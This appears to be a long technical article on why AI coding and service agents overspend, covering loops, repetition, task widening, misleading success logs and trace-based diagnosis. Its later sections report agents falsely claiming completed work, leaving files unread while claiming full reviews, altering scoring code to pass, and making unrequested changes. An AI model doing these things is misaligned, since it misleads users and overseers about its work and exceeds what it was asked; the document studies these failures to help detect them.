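| No working limit on total spending | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents at once | 11 | 6 |
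| Settings that the framework silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

Several of these faults can make a limit set by the developer ineffective. A framework may ignore the maximum number of retries a program passes to it. In the delegation entries, several child agents check a shared budget before any of them has recorded its usage, so they all go ahead.

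The mechanisms overlap, and this shows in how often the raters agreed. A second person sorted all 110 entries independently, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both raters used the mechanisms in the proportions shown in the table, they would agree by chance on about 16 per cent of the entries, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they chose the same mechanism for about 53 per cent. They agreed much better on hidden costs (kappa 0.78) and on media (0.65). Elsewhere in the paper, Khan contradicts this account by describing the sorting as one person's work, with no measure of agreement.

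Agreement was much higher, with a kappa of 0.84, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. The catalogue is therefore better evidence that these problems occurred than of what caused them. The exact figure of 63 is also uncertain, because Khan found unfixed bugs and feature requests the hardest to tell apart.

Retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue (27 of 110 entries), and unbounded retries are the largest in the scan by Hou and colleagues (17 of 68). Both shares are about a quarter, which is probably a coincidence because the categories are so loose. But one study examined code and the other collected complaints, so the two results together give some reason to check retries first.

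Neither study shows what share of runs overspend. Khan chose the projects partly because they had cost problems and then searched them for more, so the catalogue selects for failures and gives no rate. To check whether the pattern depended on this selection, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found relevant reports in 12. The problem is therefore not confined to the original 21 projects, but the number of affected projects doesn't show how often runs overspend, and only one person classified the reports from the 20 additional projects.

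The same selection effect also weakens Khan's observation that no overrun in the catalogue was prevented before a user had paid for it. Users have nothing to complain about when a limit works, so prevented overruns would rarely appear in an issue tracker.

The largest reported loss, about $2,150 by a single user, makes up most of the money lost across the incidents in the catalogue. In the framework Mastra, a component that uses a model to keep track of the run sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. A call of that size would cost $8 at the Opus 5.5 price for new input. It might never trigger a turn limit on the main agent, because the agent need not take any extra turns.

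### Loops in history compaction

One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop in compaction, the step that replaces a long history with a summary. Such a loop can arise when the next file or tool result immediately fills the context again. The program then compacts again, the agent rereads the same material, and the task makes no progress.

The loop can be expensive even if it is slow. At Opus 5.5 prices, with a context of 200,000 tokens and a summary of 5,000, reading the old context from the cache costs 4 cents, writing the summary costs 10 cents, and refilling the cache with 200,000 tokens costs $1. Each round costs $1.14, so about 206 rounds, or roughly two an hour for four days, would cost $235. The user's model and prices were different, so this calculation shows only that a slow loop can reach that total.

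Khan notes that a fix for the reported fault came within two days. However, the log of a second entry in the catalogue refers to at least ten more Claude Code issues with the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025. Anthropic's documentation now describes a limit on one form of the loop. Claude Code stops with an error if a file or tool output refills the context immediately after compaction several times in a row. The error ends the loop regardless of what the model would have done next, but a loop that does a little work between compactions might not trigger it.

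A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, describes a case closer to that second kind. The user had asked for a fairly small change to an existing project. Codex listed the changes it was going to make, compacted its history, then listed much the same changes again. It repeated this for hours and used up the user's entire weekly allowance. It sometimes returned to issues it had already dealt with, which could happen if the summary left out that they were finished. This is one user's account and doesn't establish whether the program lost that information or the model failed to use it.

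## When the model repeats itself or widens the task

A program with no faults can still produce a runaway loop, because the model chooses the next step on every turn. For example, an agent fixing a failing test might run the same failing command five times (exact repetition) or search for one function under five slightly different names (near-repetition). Once the test passes, the agent might keep running it to make sure (repeated checking of finished work) or start rewriting code that nobody asked it to touch (widening of the task).

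*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looked for loops and unrequested changes in 42,807 runs of a coding agent at Meta. It counted a run as looping if the agent kept repeating similar actions or reasoning with little or no progress, for instance by making much the same tool call three or more times in a row. It found loops in 5.2 per cent of runs and unrequested changes in 6.6 per cent. A language model classified the runs, with a required precision of at least 80 per cent, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may be false alarms.

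### Exact repeats

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use a stricter definition that needs no judgement about progress. An action is a repeat if the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments earlier in the run and got exactly the same result. If aₜ is the call at step t and oₜ is its result, then

step t is a repeat if (aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step i

Calls that differ only in spacing or argument order can still count as repeats, but their results must match character for character. Rerunning the tests after an edit is therefore not a repeat if the output has changed.

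One of their agents, running the small open model Qwen3-8B, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It searched from row 3, column 0 and got back the server at that position. Later it made the same search twice more and got the same answer, because it had not yet marked the server. It eventually did so.

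The rule is wrong in some cases. An agent that checks on a slow build and keeps getting "still running" counts as repeating itself, even if waiting is the right thing to do. A stuck agent whose tool prints the current time never counts as repeating itself, because the changing time makes each result different.

Chen and colleagues call any run with at least one repeat a looping run, so the term includes much milder cases than runaway loops. On CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding puzzles into tasks with many tool calls, Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 repeats, with 10.5 more actions and 11,000 more transcript tokens than its other runs. The transcript figure counts each piece of text once, so the difference in billed input was probably larger. Every run had a limit of 30 turns, so the study could not include an agent repeating itself for hours.

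### Repeats with small changes

Chen and colleagues also counted looser kinds of repetition in Qwen3-8B's runs, first with the full history and then with a history that the program summarised whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. For the full-history runs, the last column gives the odds of failure for tasks with the pattern divided by the odds for tasks without it, so a value above 1 means that tasks with the pattern failed more often.

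| Pattern | Share of actions, full history | Share of actions, summarised | Odds ratio of failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same call, same result | 6.6% | 24.8% | 1.62 |
| Same tool, with the same result or barely changed arguments | 46.7% | 34.3% | 0.68 |
| Different call, result already in the context | 21.1% | 22.5% | 0.69 |
| Alternating between two sets of arguments | 0.4% | 0.3% | 3.10 |
| Same call, new result | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.00 |

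With the full history, near-repeats made up almost half of all actions, and they were more common in the tasks the agent solved. An agent that tries small variations is often exploring. Alternating between two sets of arguments looks much worse, but it occurred in only about 3 per cent of tasks.

Near-repetition is therefore hard to identify from the calls alone. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes ToolPulse, a program that monitors a coding agent and sends it advice. It looks for "strategic fixation", where the agent persists with an approach that isn't working. ToolPulse flagged this 1,841 times, in 570 of 1,080 runs, but a language model reviewing these flags rejected 700. Identical calls in a row triggered ToolPulse in only 34 runs. The repeated file views in expensive runs, described earlier, are ambiguous for the same reason.

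### How lost history leads to repeated work

An agent may repeat a step that has dropped out of its history. To test this, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories from CodeGym runs, each ending shortly before Qwen3-8B had to choose an action, and made two versions of each. One version kept the most recent completed call and its result, and the other left them out. The model repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the record was kept and 48.8 per cent when it was removed. Since the record was the only difference, this is good evidence that losing it causes immediate repetition.

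The effect also appears over whole runs. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs with the full history, 57.3 per cent when the program summarised at 4,096 tokens, and 64.7 per cent when it summarised at 2,048. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1 to 61.9 per cent on the tasks long enough to trigger a summary. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in about 44 per cent of runs either way.

A small model, at least, often fails to use a record that it has, so missing records don't explain every repeat. In 25.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that its context still contained word for word. In another 32.1 per cent, it repeated only calls that the program had already summarised. Adding a list of past actions to the summary did not help, and with one such list the agent looped in 62.7 per cent of runs.

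Those thresholds are tiny by the standards of commercial agents, which can work with contexts of 200,000 tokens and so compact far less often. But stronger models also redo work when facts are dropped from their context. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) gave GPT-5.5 planning tasks with a limit of 24 turns and compared a full history with one that dropped older turns to shrink the context fivefold. The average number of calls to look up information rose from 21.0 to 63.9. The completion rate went from 80 to 85 per cent, a difference well within chance, so the success rate alone would not have shown the threefold increase in lookups.

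Restoring the dropped facts removed about half of the extra lookups. A summary of the same length that kept the facts avoided most of the extra lookups, which suggests that the missing facts matter more than the shorter context. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent can look at its surroundings again, dropping old turns caused no such increase.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, examined what happens immediately after compaction. They stopped agents at 590 compaction points in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, and continued each run from the same state with and without the new summary. On the first action, the summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions and about three more repeated calls per 100 continuations. The increase in repeated calls was larger on the second action. This comparison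 is stronger than one between whole runs because both continuations face the same remaining task.

### Training a model on its own repeats

Chen and colleagues used the repeats as training data. They ran the agent on practice tasks and searched for repeats that it later got out of. From each one, they made a pair of choices for the same history. The bad choice is the repeated call, and the good choice is the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call again. In the server example, the bad choice is searching again and the good one is marking the server as visited. A program can find these pairs by comparing text, so nobody has to judge whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B, 83 per cent came from failed runs.

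The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good choice more likely relative to the bad one. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

Here p is a choice's probability under the model in training and p₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor, set to 0.05. The loss falls when the good choice gains probability relative to the bad one, compared with the original model.

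On 300 new CodeGym tasks, with summaries at 4,096 tokens, the results before and after training were:

| Model | Runs with a repeat | Actions per task | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 23,900 → 12,700 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 13,300 → 8,600 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 11,400 → 8,100 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

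The choice of pairs matters. In a separate test with equal amounts of training, training on about 1,000 real pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 9.4 per cent, while training on pairs of random actions from the model's own runs left it at 69.5 per cent.

Part of the improvement comes from the agent stopping sooner. At points where the original Qwen3-8B had repeated itself, the trained version gave a final answer 24.0 per cent of the time, up from 3.6 per cent. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to repeat itself. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7 per cent, but the agent took only 1.6 actions per task and solved fewer tasks. The standard training also reduced repetition at comparable points in a run. Between the sixth and tenth actions, the share of repeats fell from 22.3 to 4.1 per cent.

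The benefit varies outside CodeGym. A version trained on additional environments looped on 1.2 per cent of the web research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, down from 22.4 per cent before training, and answered just as accurately. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it still looped in 83.5 per cent of runs, and its success rate fell from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent.

### Whether repetition makes runs fail

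Runs in which the agent repeats itself fail more often. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85 per cent of its looping runs and 68 per cent of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48 and 12 per cent. Chen and colleagues found a gap in all six models they compared. Hard tasks could explain it, since they take more turns and give the agent more chances to repeat itself.

Some of their own data suggest this. Qwen3-8B's looping runs had 10.5 more actions than its other runs, but only 6.5 of those were repeats, so about four were ordinary actions. In the table of patterns, calls that returned new information were more strongly associated with failure (odds ratio 2.00) than exact repeats were (1.62), even though they were not wasted in the same way.

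A better test is to block repeated calls and see whether the agent solves more tasks. Chen and colleagues did this with a blocker that returned the earlier result and a warning instead of running the call again. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeats in 71.3 per cent of tasks, and its success rate was 25.3 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent without the blocker. The blocker didn't reduce token use, because the model still had to generate every refused call. This shows that running the duplicate calls was not what made the tasks fail, though the agent might still have solved more tasks if it had used those turns for something else.

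The training results are better evidence of whether repeats cause failures. If repeats caused the whole 17-point gap in Qwen3-8B's failure rates, removing them from 51 per cent of runs should have raised its success rate by about 9 points (0.51 × 17), but it rose by only 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, whose gap was 23 points, the same calculation predicts a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was 7.2.

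So repetition may prevent the larger model from solving some tasks while making little difference to the smaller one, which perhaps could not have solved those tasks anyway. However, the training changed more than repetition. Answering earlier could have cancelled some of the benefit for Qwen3-8B, and making better choices in general could have produced some of the gain for Qwen3-14B. The trained Qwen3-14B result also comes from a single run of the 300 tasks.

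Yang and colleagues tested a milder intervention on bug fixes in Python, C++ and Java. Three models fixed 101 of 270 bugs without assistance, and between 99 and 105 with each of four kinds of advice from ToolPulse. Identical calls were too rare in these runs to affect the totals much, but strategic fixation was common enough to do so. The agents made a real change of approach after 62 per cent of the valid warnings about fixation, yet still fixed about as many bugs. Exact repetition was harder to stop. It ended after 80 of 164 warnings, and in 60 of those 80 cases the agent later started repeating itself again.

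Successful agents also repeat themselves. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) lists step repetition as one way groups of agents fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list to agents investigating faults. For Gemini-3-Flash, it reports step repetition in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones.

There is better evidence that intervention saves money. Nanda and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment at Meta in which a second program watched the agent and sent it corrections on half of the live traffic. Runs in that half used significantly fewer tokens per session, and engineers had to step in less often. The corrections also covered failed tool calls and ignored instructions, so the saving does not come only from correcting loops.

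### Checking work that is already finished

An agent that doesn't recognise that it has finished will keep calling tools, and a summarised history can make this more likely.

Min and colleagues took AppWorld runs that had been compacted at least once and went back to the decision just before each run ended. They sampled the agent's next action ten times under three versions of the history. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples when it had the summary, 66.6 per cent with the full history, and 77.2 per cent with only the most recent turns. Dropping old turns removed more of the history than summarising did, but the agent was more likely to stop. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary makes it less clear how far the agent has got, although they did not separate this from other explanations, such as missing facts.

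*RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data. Its open model tended to repeat a tool call when the task was complete, so the developers added a reminder to write its summary instead. The reminder was needed 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached a limit on calls.

Repeated reviewing also produced a bill of almost $500 for Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor. Albergotti (2026) writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* that a software glitch had erased his Codex chats, and after reinstalling the app he asked Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent then repeatedly went over the same data on his home computer while he was travelling in Europe with a poor connection. OpenAI charged him for automatic top-ups of $5 each, on some days more than 20 times, and he had never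 set a limit on them.

Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the project's prompt, which Codex had also written, "too literally". A model can produce a plausible explanation of an earlier run even without a record of that run, and Albergotti published no record to check this one against. His account is consistent with a prompt with no stopping condition, but also with a summary that left out the reviews the agent had already finished.

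### When the task grows

An agent can also finish the job it was given and move on to others. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Wouldn't Stop* describes an agent asked to fix an unreliable test. The test passes after three minutes, but the agent goes on to read neighbouring files, improve a helper function, rename a parameter and start restructuring the test data. It changes 400 lines in twelve files in total. The example is illustrative, not a documented incident, but it matches what Nanda and colleagues call unrequested changes, in which the agent edits unrelated files or makes changes outside the user's request.

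The extra work is expensive because it comes when the history is longest. In the earlier example at Opus 5.5 prices, an agent that stops after 20 turns costs $0.55. If it takes another 20 turns to tidy up, the total is $1.21. A search for repeats would find nothing, since every edit is new and looks useful.

Agents can also read far more than a task needs. Yang and colleagues checked 1,350 runs for steps with unusually long output or running time, and had a language model judge whether each one was excessive exploration. The model found at least one excessive step in 400 runs, about 30 per cent. But it judged 2,391 of the 3,191 steps reasonable, so a large search usually doesn't mean that the agent has gone wrong.

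A newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily reduce both looping and task widening. In a comparison at Meta, Nanda and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 made unrequested changes in fewer runs than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5.2 per cent against 6.6 per cent) but looped in more (3.6 per cent against 2.2 per cent). Engineers may have given Opus harder tasks, which could account for some of the extra loops.

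## Why the logs report success

An agent that repeats a search a hundred times, or rewrites code nobody asked it to touch, usually causes no errors. Ordinary logs mainly record errors, so the log of such a run can look much like that of a normal one.

### What a success entry certifies

A log can record success at five levels.

| Entry | What it certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
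| Request answered | The provider accepted the model call and returned a reply | The reply may ask for the same search as the last ten |
| Tool call succeeded | The tool ran and returned something in the expected form | The result may be empty, or the agent may have picked the wrong tool |
| Process exited normally | The program reached its end without an unhandled error | The program may have caught an error and carried on |
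| Agent finished | The model stopped calling tools, or wrote "success" in a status field | The work may be incomplete |
| Final test passed | The result met the conditions in the test | The test may leave out part of what the user wanted |

None of these entries depends on the number of turns or the cost, so a run of four turns and a run of 120 can produce the same entry at every level.

Only the final test examines the result itself. In the example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Even a good test of the outcome doesn't measure effort, which Anthropic's sample evaluation of a coding agent tracks separately by counting turns, tool calls and tokens.

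### The log of a 120-turn run

In a constructed example, a company's agent has to find the notice period in a supplier contract. By turn 15 it has read the contract, which gives 90 days. On turn 16 it searches for later amendments, and the search tool returns an empty list. The agent tries different wording, gets another empty list, and keeps searching until turn 119. On turn 120 it answers "90 days" and names the contract. An automatic check confirms that the answer gives a period and names a real document.

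An ordinary log, with the repeated lines counted instead of listed, might contain this:

```
10:02:11  run 4127 started
10:22:04  model requests: 120   failed: 0
10:22:04  tool calls: 119       failed: 0
10:22:05  answer check: passed
10:22:05  run 4127 finished     status: success   exit code: 0
```

Every line in the log is accurate, but the log doesn't show that 104 of the 119 tool calls found nothing. The count of 120 requests suggests a problem only to someone who knows how many the task normally takes.

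The log also leaves out the cost. Suppose the context starts at 10,000 tokens, each of the first 15 turns adds 2,000, and each empty search adds 600. The model writes 500 tokens on every turn. At Opus 5.5 prices with caching, the run processes about 7.8 million input tokens and costs $3.26, of which $2.85 is spent from turn 16 onward. If the median run for the task takes 20 turns and costs 55 cents, as in the earlier example, this run costs about six times as much.

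### How the expense stays hidden

The search tool recorded success because an empty list is a valid reply. It is the right reply if the contract has no amendments, so the tool can't treat every empty list as an error. In *My agent wasn't flaky. I just couldn't see it looping*, Saxena describes a log in which the same search returned "null" four times in a row, with no line marked as an error. Saxena restarted the program, blamed the outside service and moved on. This is one developer's account, and it promotes Saxena's own monitoring tool.

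No single call in the constructed run was large enough to attract attention either. The most expensive model call was the first, at 6 cents, and the largest request contained 102,400 tokens. No call would have reached a limit of 10 cents or 200,000 tokens.

A log that keeps only the final status of each step omits retries. If a step fails nine times and works on the tenth attempt, the log shows one success. The provider still charges for any model calls made between attempts.

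When an agent starts child agents, their cost may be recorded separately from its own. According to a guide to monitoring agents from AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, a run can look cheap in the parent's record while its children do most of the spending. Suppose a parent takes 20 turns and starts six children that take 120 turns each, at the earlier prices of $0.55 for the parent and $5.49 for each child. The whole run costs $33.49, but if each child has its own record, the parent's record shows only $0.55. Costs that the operator cannot see properly were also the second-largest group in Khan's catalogue.

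Averages hide rare runaway runs. *The average run is lying to you*, a post by Pydantic, which sells monitoring software, describes a support agent that normally calls three tools. One run in the last ten thousand called forty tools and cost $12 without raising an error, and there were probably a dozen more like it that month. If 13 runs in 10,000 were like this, they would add $156 to the bill but raise the average number of tool calls by only about 0.05.

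Pydantic recommends comparing the average with the 90th percentile, which helps when long runs are common. The 13 long runs in 10,000 are only the top 0.13 per cent, so even the 99th percentile would stay at its usual level. Sorting the runs by cost would show them immediately.

### False claims of completion

An agent can wrongly report success even when every technical entry in the log is accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 public tau2-bench runs by agents using models from eight families. In this benchmark, agents handle simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A program scores each run against the correct final state, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success.

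The agents failed 1,730 of the runs. In 616 of these (36 per cent), the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed the action, for example by reporting a refund that was not in the database. Advani identified these claims by searching for set phrases, and a human reader agreed with the labels in 91.5 per cent of the 200 cases checked. Another 361 closing messages were ambiguous.

False claims made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 48 per cent in the shop tasks, but only 3 per cent in the phone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This may have prevented false claims, but only one group of tasks worked this way, so the difference could have other causes.

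These percentages are shares of failed runs. The 616 false claims equal 6 per cent of all 9,876 runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7 per cent of the success claims were false. An agent's claim was therefore usually right, mainly because the agents usually succeeded.

Advani also analysed runs from AppWorld, where the agent writes its result in a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so Advani excluded them. The other two sometimes reported failure, but they wrote "success" in 1,425 (76 per cent) of the 1,879 failed runs where they gave a status. The models in these runs, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now old.

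Other language models asked to judge the run did not reliably tell false successes from real ones. Advani measured how often a judge would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would score 0.5. The best of five judge models on tau2-bench scored 0.64, even though some versions of the test gave the judges the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of completion. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it needed retraining for each type of business.

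Newer models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five tasks that involved reviewing a collection of files. Every collection fitted within the models' context limits. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent.

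In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. The figures combine all five tasks, so harder tasks may account for some of that difference. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reviewing difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

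The final message is a poor record of the run both for the agents in this study, which did too little work, and for a runaway loop, which does too much. An agent that doesn't mention unread files may also leave out 104 empty searches.

### Correct results by a faulty route

A run can also break the rules and still pass a real test of the outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on the airline and shop tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with four attempts at each task, and had GPT-5 check the full record of each run against six requirements. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

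Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successful runs broke at least one requirement. The table shows the success rate before and after removing those runs.

| Model | Shop | Airline |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

On the original score, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking in the shop tasks, but the order reversed after the runs with violations were removed. The share of shop tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts fell from 58 to 24 per cent.

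Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 95 per cent of them. They did not do the same for the successes it had passed, so the true share of violations could be higher. The count also treats all violations alike, so describing a rule wrongly counts as much as carrying out a forbidden action.

Many violations may be harmless. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked tau2-bench runs with perfect scores and found that a large share of the violations came from agents writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited. In 11 cases the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. The example given, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct.

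Wasted work matters more for cost than broken rules do. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,136 OpenHands runs that had passed the tests on 47 SWE-bench Verified problems. It combined several successful runs of each problem into a map of known solutions and scored the other runs against that map. The score also reflected whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. Runs that scored below a fixed cut-off counted as "Lucky Passes".

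Lucky Passes made up 10.7 per cent of successful runs, ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. When agents in these runs retried a step without changing their approach, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps each time, compared with 2.7 in the best-rated runs. Every Lucky Pass received the same "pass" as a direct solution.

But a Lucky Pass is not necessarily expensive. Of the 122 cases, 42 reached a solution through repeated, poorly organised attempts and 5 explored far too much. Together, these 47 make up about 4 per cent of all successful runs. Another 19 were short runs without any testing, and 15 took a valid but unusual route.

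### When a correct result is enough

A user can reasonably ignore how an agent reached a correct result if someone can check the whole result, the run changed nothing else, and the cost is small or fixed. In such cases, requiring a particular route can mean rejecting good work, as the 15 valid but unusual solutions show. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one, though the airline might not have considered it better.

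A test often covers only part of what the user needs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. It also lists cases in which agents copied a fix from the project's later history or altered the scoring code to report success. A pass obtained in either way is no evidence that the agent can solve the next problem.

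The person who receives the answer may also not be the one who pays for the run. In the contract example, one run costs $2.71 more than usual, which hardly matters. If the search tool is broken and the company runs 1,000 such tasks a day, every log still ends with "success", but the extra cost is about $2,700 a day.

The user also can't be sure that "90 days" is correct. The 104 empty lists could mean that the contract has no amendments, or that the search stopped working on turn 16. The automatic check passes either way, because it only requires a period and a real document. A user who knew that the search had failed would look for an amendment before relying on the answer.

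## What a turn-by-turn record contains and how to diagnose a run with it

The log of the contract run did not show that all 104 searches had come back empty, but a turn-by-turn record, also called a trace, would have. A trace lists every turn in order, with the text sent to the model, the model's reply, the tool calls and their results, and the tokens used. An operator can use it to compare an expensive run with an ordinary one, find the turn where they begin to differ, and test an explanation for the difference.

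### What to record

| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Turn number, start time and end time | The order of events, and whether a pause was long enough for the cache to expire |
| Agent and parent agent | Which agent spent the money, and which one started it |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether two runs are comparable |
| Input to the model | Whether the agent still had an earlier result when it repeated a call |
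| Output of the model | Which action the model chose, and any reason it gave |
| Tool arguments and results | Whether a call was an exact repeat, a near-repeat or a source of new information |
| Tokens of new input, cache writes, cache reads and output | Which kind of token made the run expensive |
| Errors and retries | Whether the program made model calls that don't count as turns |
| Reason for stopping | Whether the run ended because of the model, a bound, a crash or a person |

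AAIF also recommends marking every tool call that changes something outside the run, and noting whether anyone approved it.

Many logs record what the agent wrote but not what it had read, which makes diagnosis much harder. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent examine 220 failed runs and name the step at which failure became inevitable. It chose the right step in 30 per cent of runs with the full record, 19 per cent without the models' inputs, and 17 per cent when both the inputs and the description of the system were missing.

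Recording the model's input at each turn is especially important for diagnosing loops. An agent may repeat a search after compaction has removed the earlier result, or while that result is still in its context. A better summary would help only in the first case, and a record that contains only outputs looks the same in both.

Storing every input in full takes a lot of space because each one contains the whole history so far. In the earlier run of 120 turns that added 2,000 tokens each, the inputs total 15.48 million tokens, or about 62 MB at four characters per token. Without the repeated history, they total only 248,000 tokens, or about 1 MB. A program can store just the new text from each turn and rebuild any input later, as long as it records each compaction and the summary that replaced the history.

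### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products can read it. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation with its name, start and end time, attributes and the ID of its parent span. The parent IDs link the spans into a tree.

A set of conventions for generative AI gives these spans standard names. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call takes its name from the operation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agents that make those calls. In outline, turns 15 to 17 of the contract run would look like this:

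```
invoke_agent contract-agent
  chat claude-opus-5-5
  execute_tool read_document
  chat claude-opus-5-5
  execute_tool search_documents
  chat claude-opus-5-5
  execute_tool search_documents
```

Here a turn is a chat span plus the tool span that follows it. According to AAIF, OpenHands groups the two under an extra span for each step. A child agent's spans can form a branch of the parent's trace or a separate trace linked to it.

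Attributes on the spans hold the token counts and the reason the model stopped generating. Version 1.40 of the conventions added counts for cached tokens and version 1.41 added counts for reasoning tokens, both of which are needed to work out a cost (Greptime, 2026). Version 1.40 also came with a guide to calculating input tokens for Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports new input, cache writes and cache reads separately, so a program that reads only the figure labelled "input" misses most of a long run's tokens.

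A trace leaves out the text of the messages unless the operator turns on content capture, which the course page *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes as opt-in. A default trace of the contract run would show 104 searches in a row and what each turn cost, but not that the searches found nothing or whether their wording changed. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, suggests storing very large inputs and outputs elsewhere and putting a reference to them in the span.

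Because of the privacy risk, AAIF advises capturing full text only for a sample of runs, for failures, or while debugging. An operator following that advice would probably not have captured the text of the contract run, because the run succeeded and a 1 per cent sample would be unlikely to include it. Operators could instead keep the text of every run for a few days, then delete it for all but the expensive ones.

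Many tool calls run outside the agent's program. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, specifies the names of the fields that carry a trace's ID with each call, so the tool server's spans can join the same tree. In the contract run, those spans might have shown whether the search server queried its index at all.

The conventions are unfinished, so names can still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development", and had no official release by 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss traces that use only the new one.

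### Comparing the run with a typical one

Diagnosis starts with comparing the runaway run to a run of the same task, by the same model and agent version, that cost close to the median. The cheapest run is a poor choice for comparison because the agent may have skipped a check.

A run's input is its number of turns multiplied by its average input per turn. The ratio between two runs therefore splits into two factors:

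ratio of input = ratio of turns × ratio of input per turn

The earlier 120-turn run averaged 129,000 input tokens per turn, against 29,000 for the 20-turn run. With six times as many turns and about 4.45 times as many input tokens per turn, it used about 27 times as many input tokens in total. With caching, it cost ten times as much in total, because it had six times as many turns and each turn cost 1.67 times as much on average.

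The contract run also took 120 turns, but its numbers are quite different.

| | Typical run | Run adding 2,000 tokens per turn | Contract run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turns | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Input tokens | 580,000 | 15,480,000 | 7,836,000 |
| Input per turn | 29,000 | 129,000 | 65,300 |
| Cost with caching | $0.55 | $5.49 | $3.26 |
| Cost per turn | 2.73¢ | 4.57¢ | 2.72¢ |

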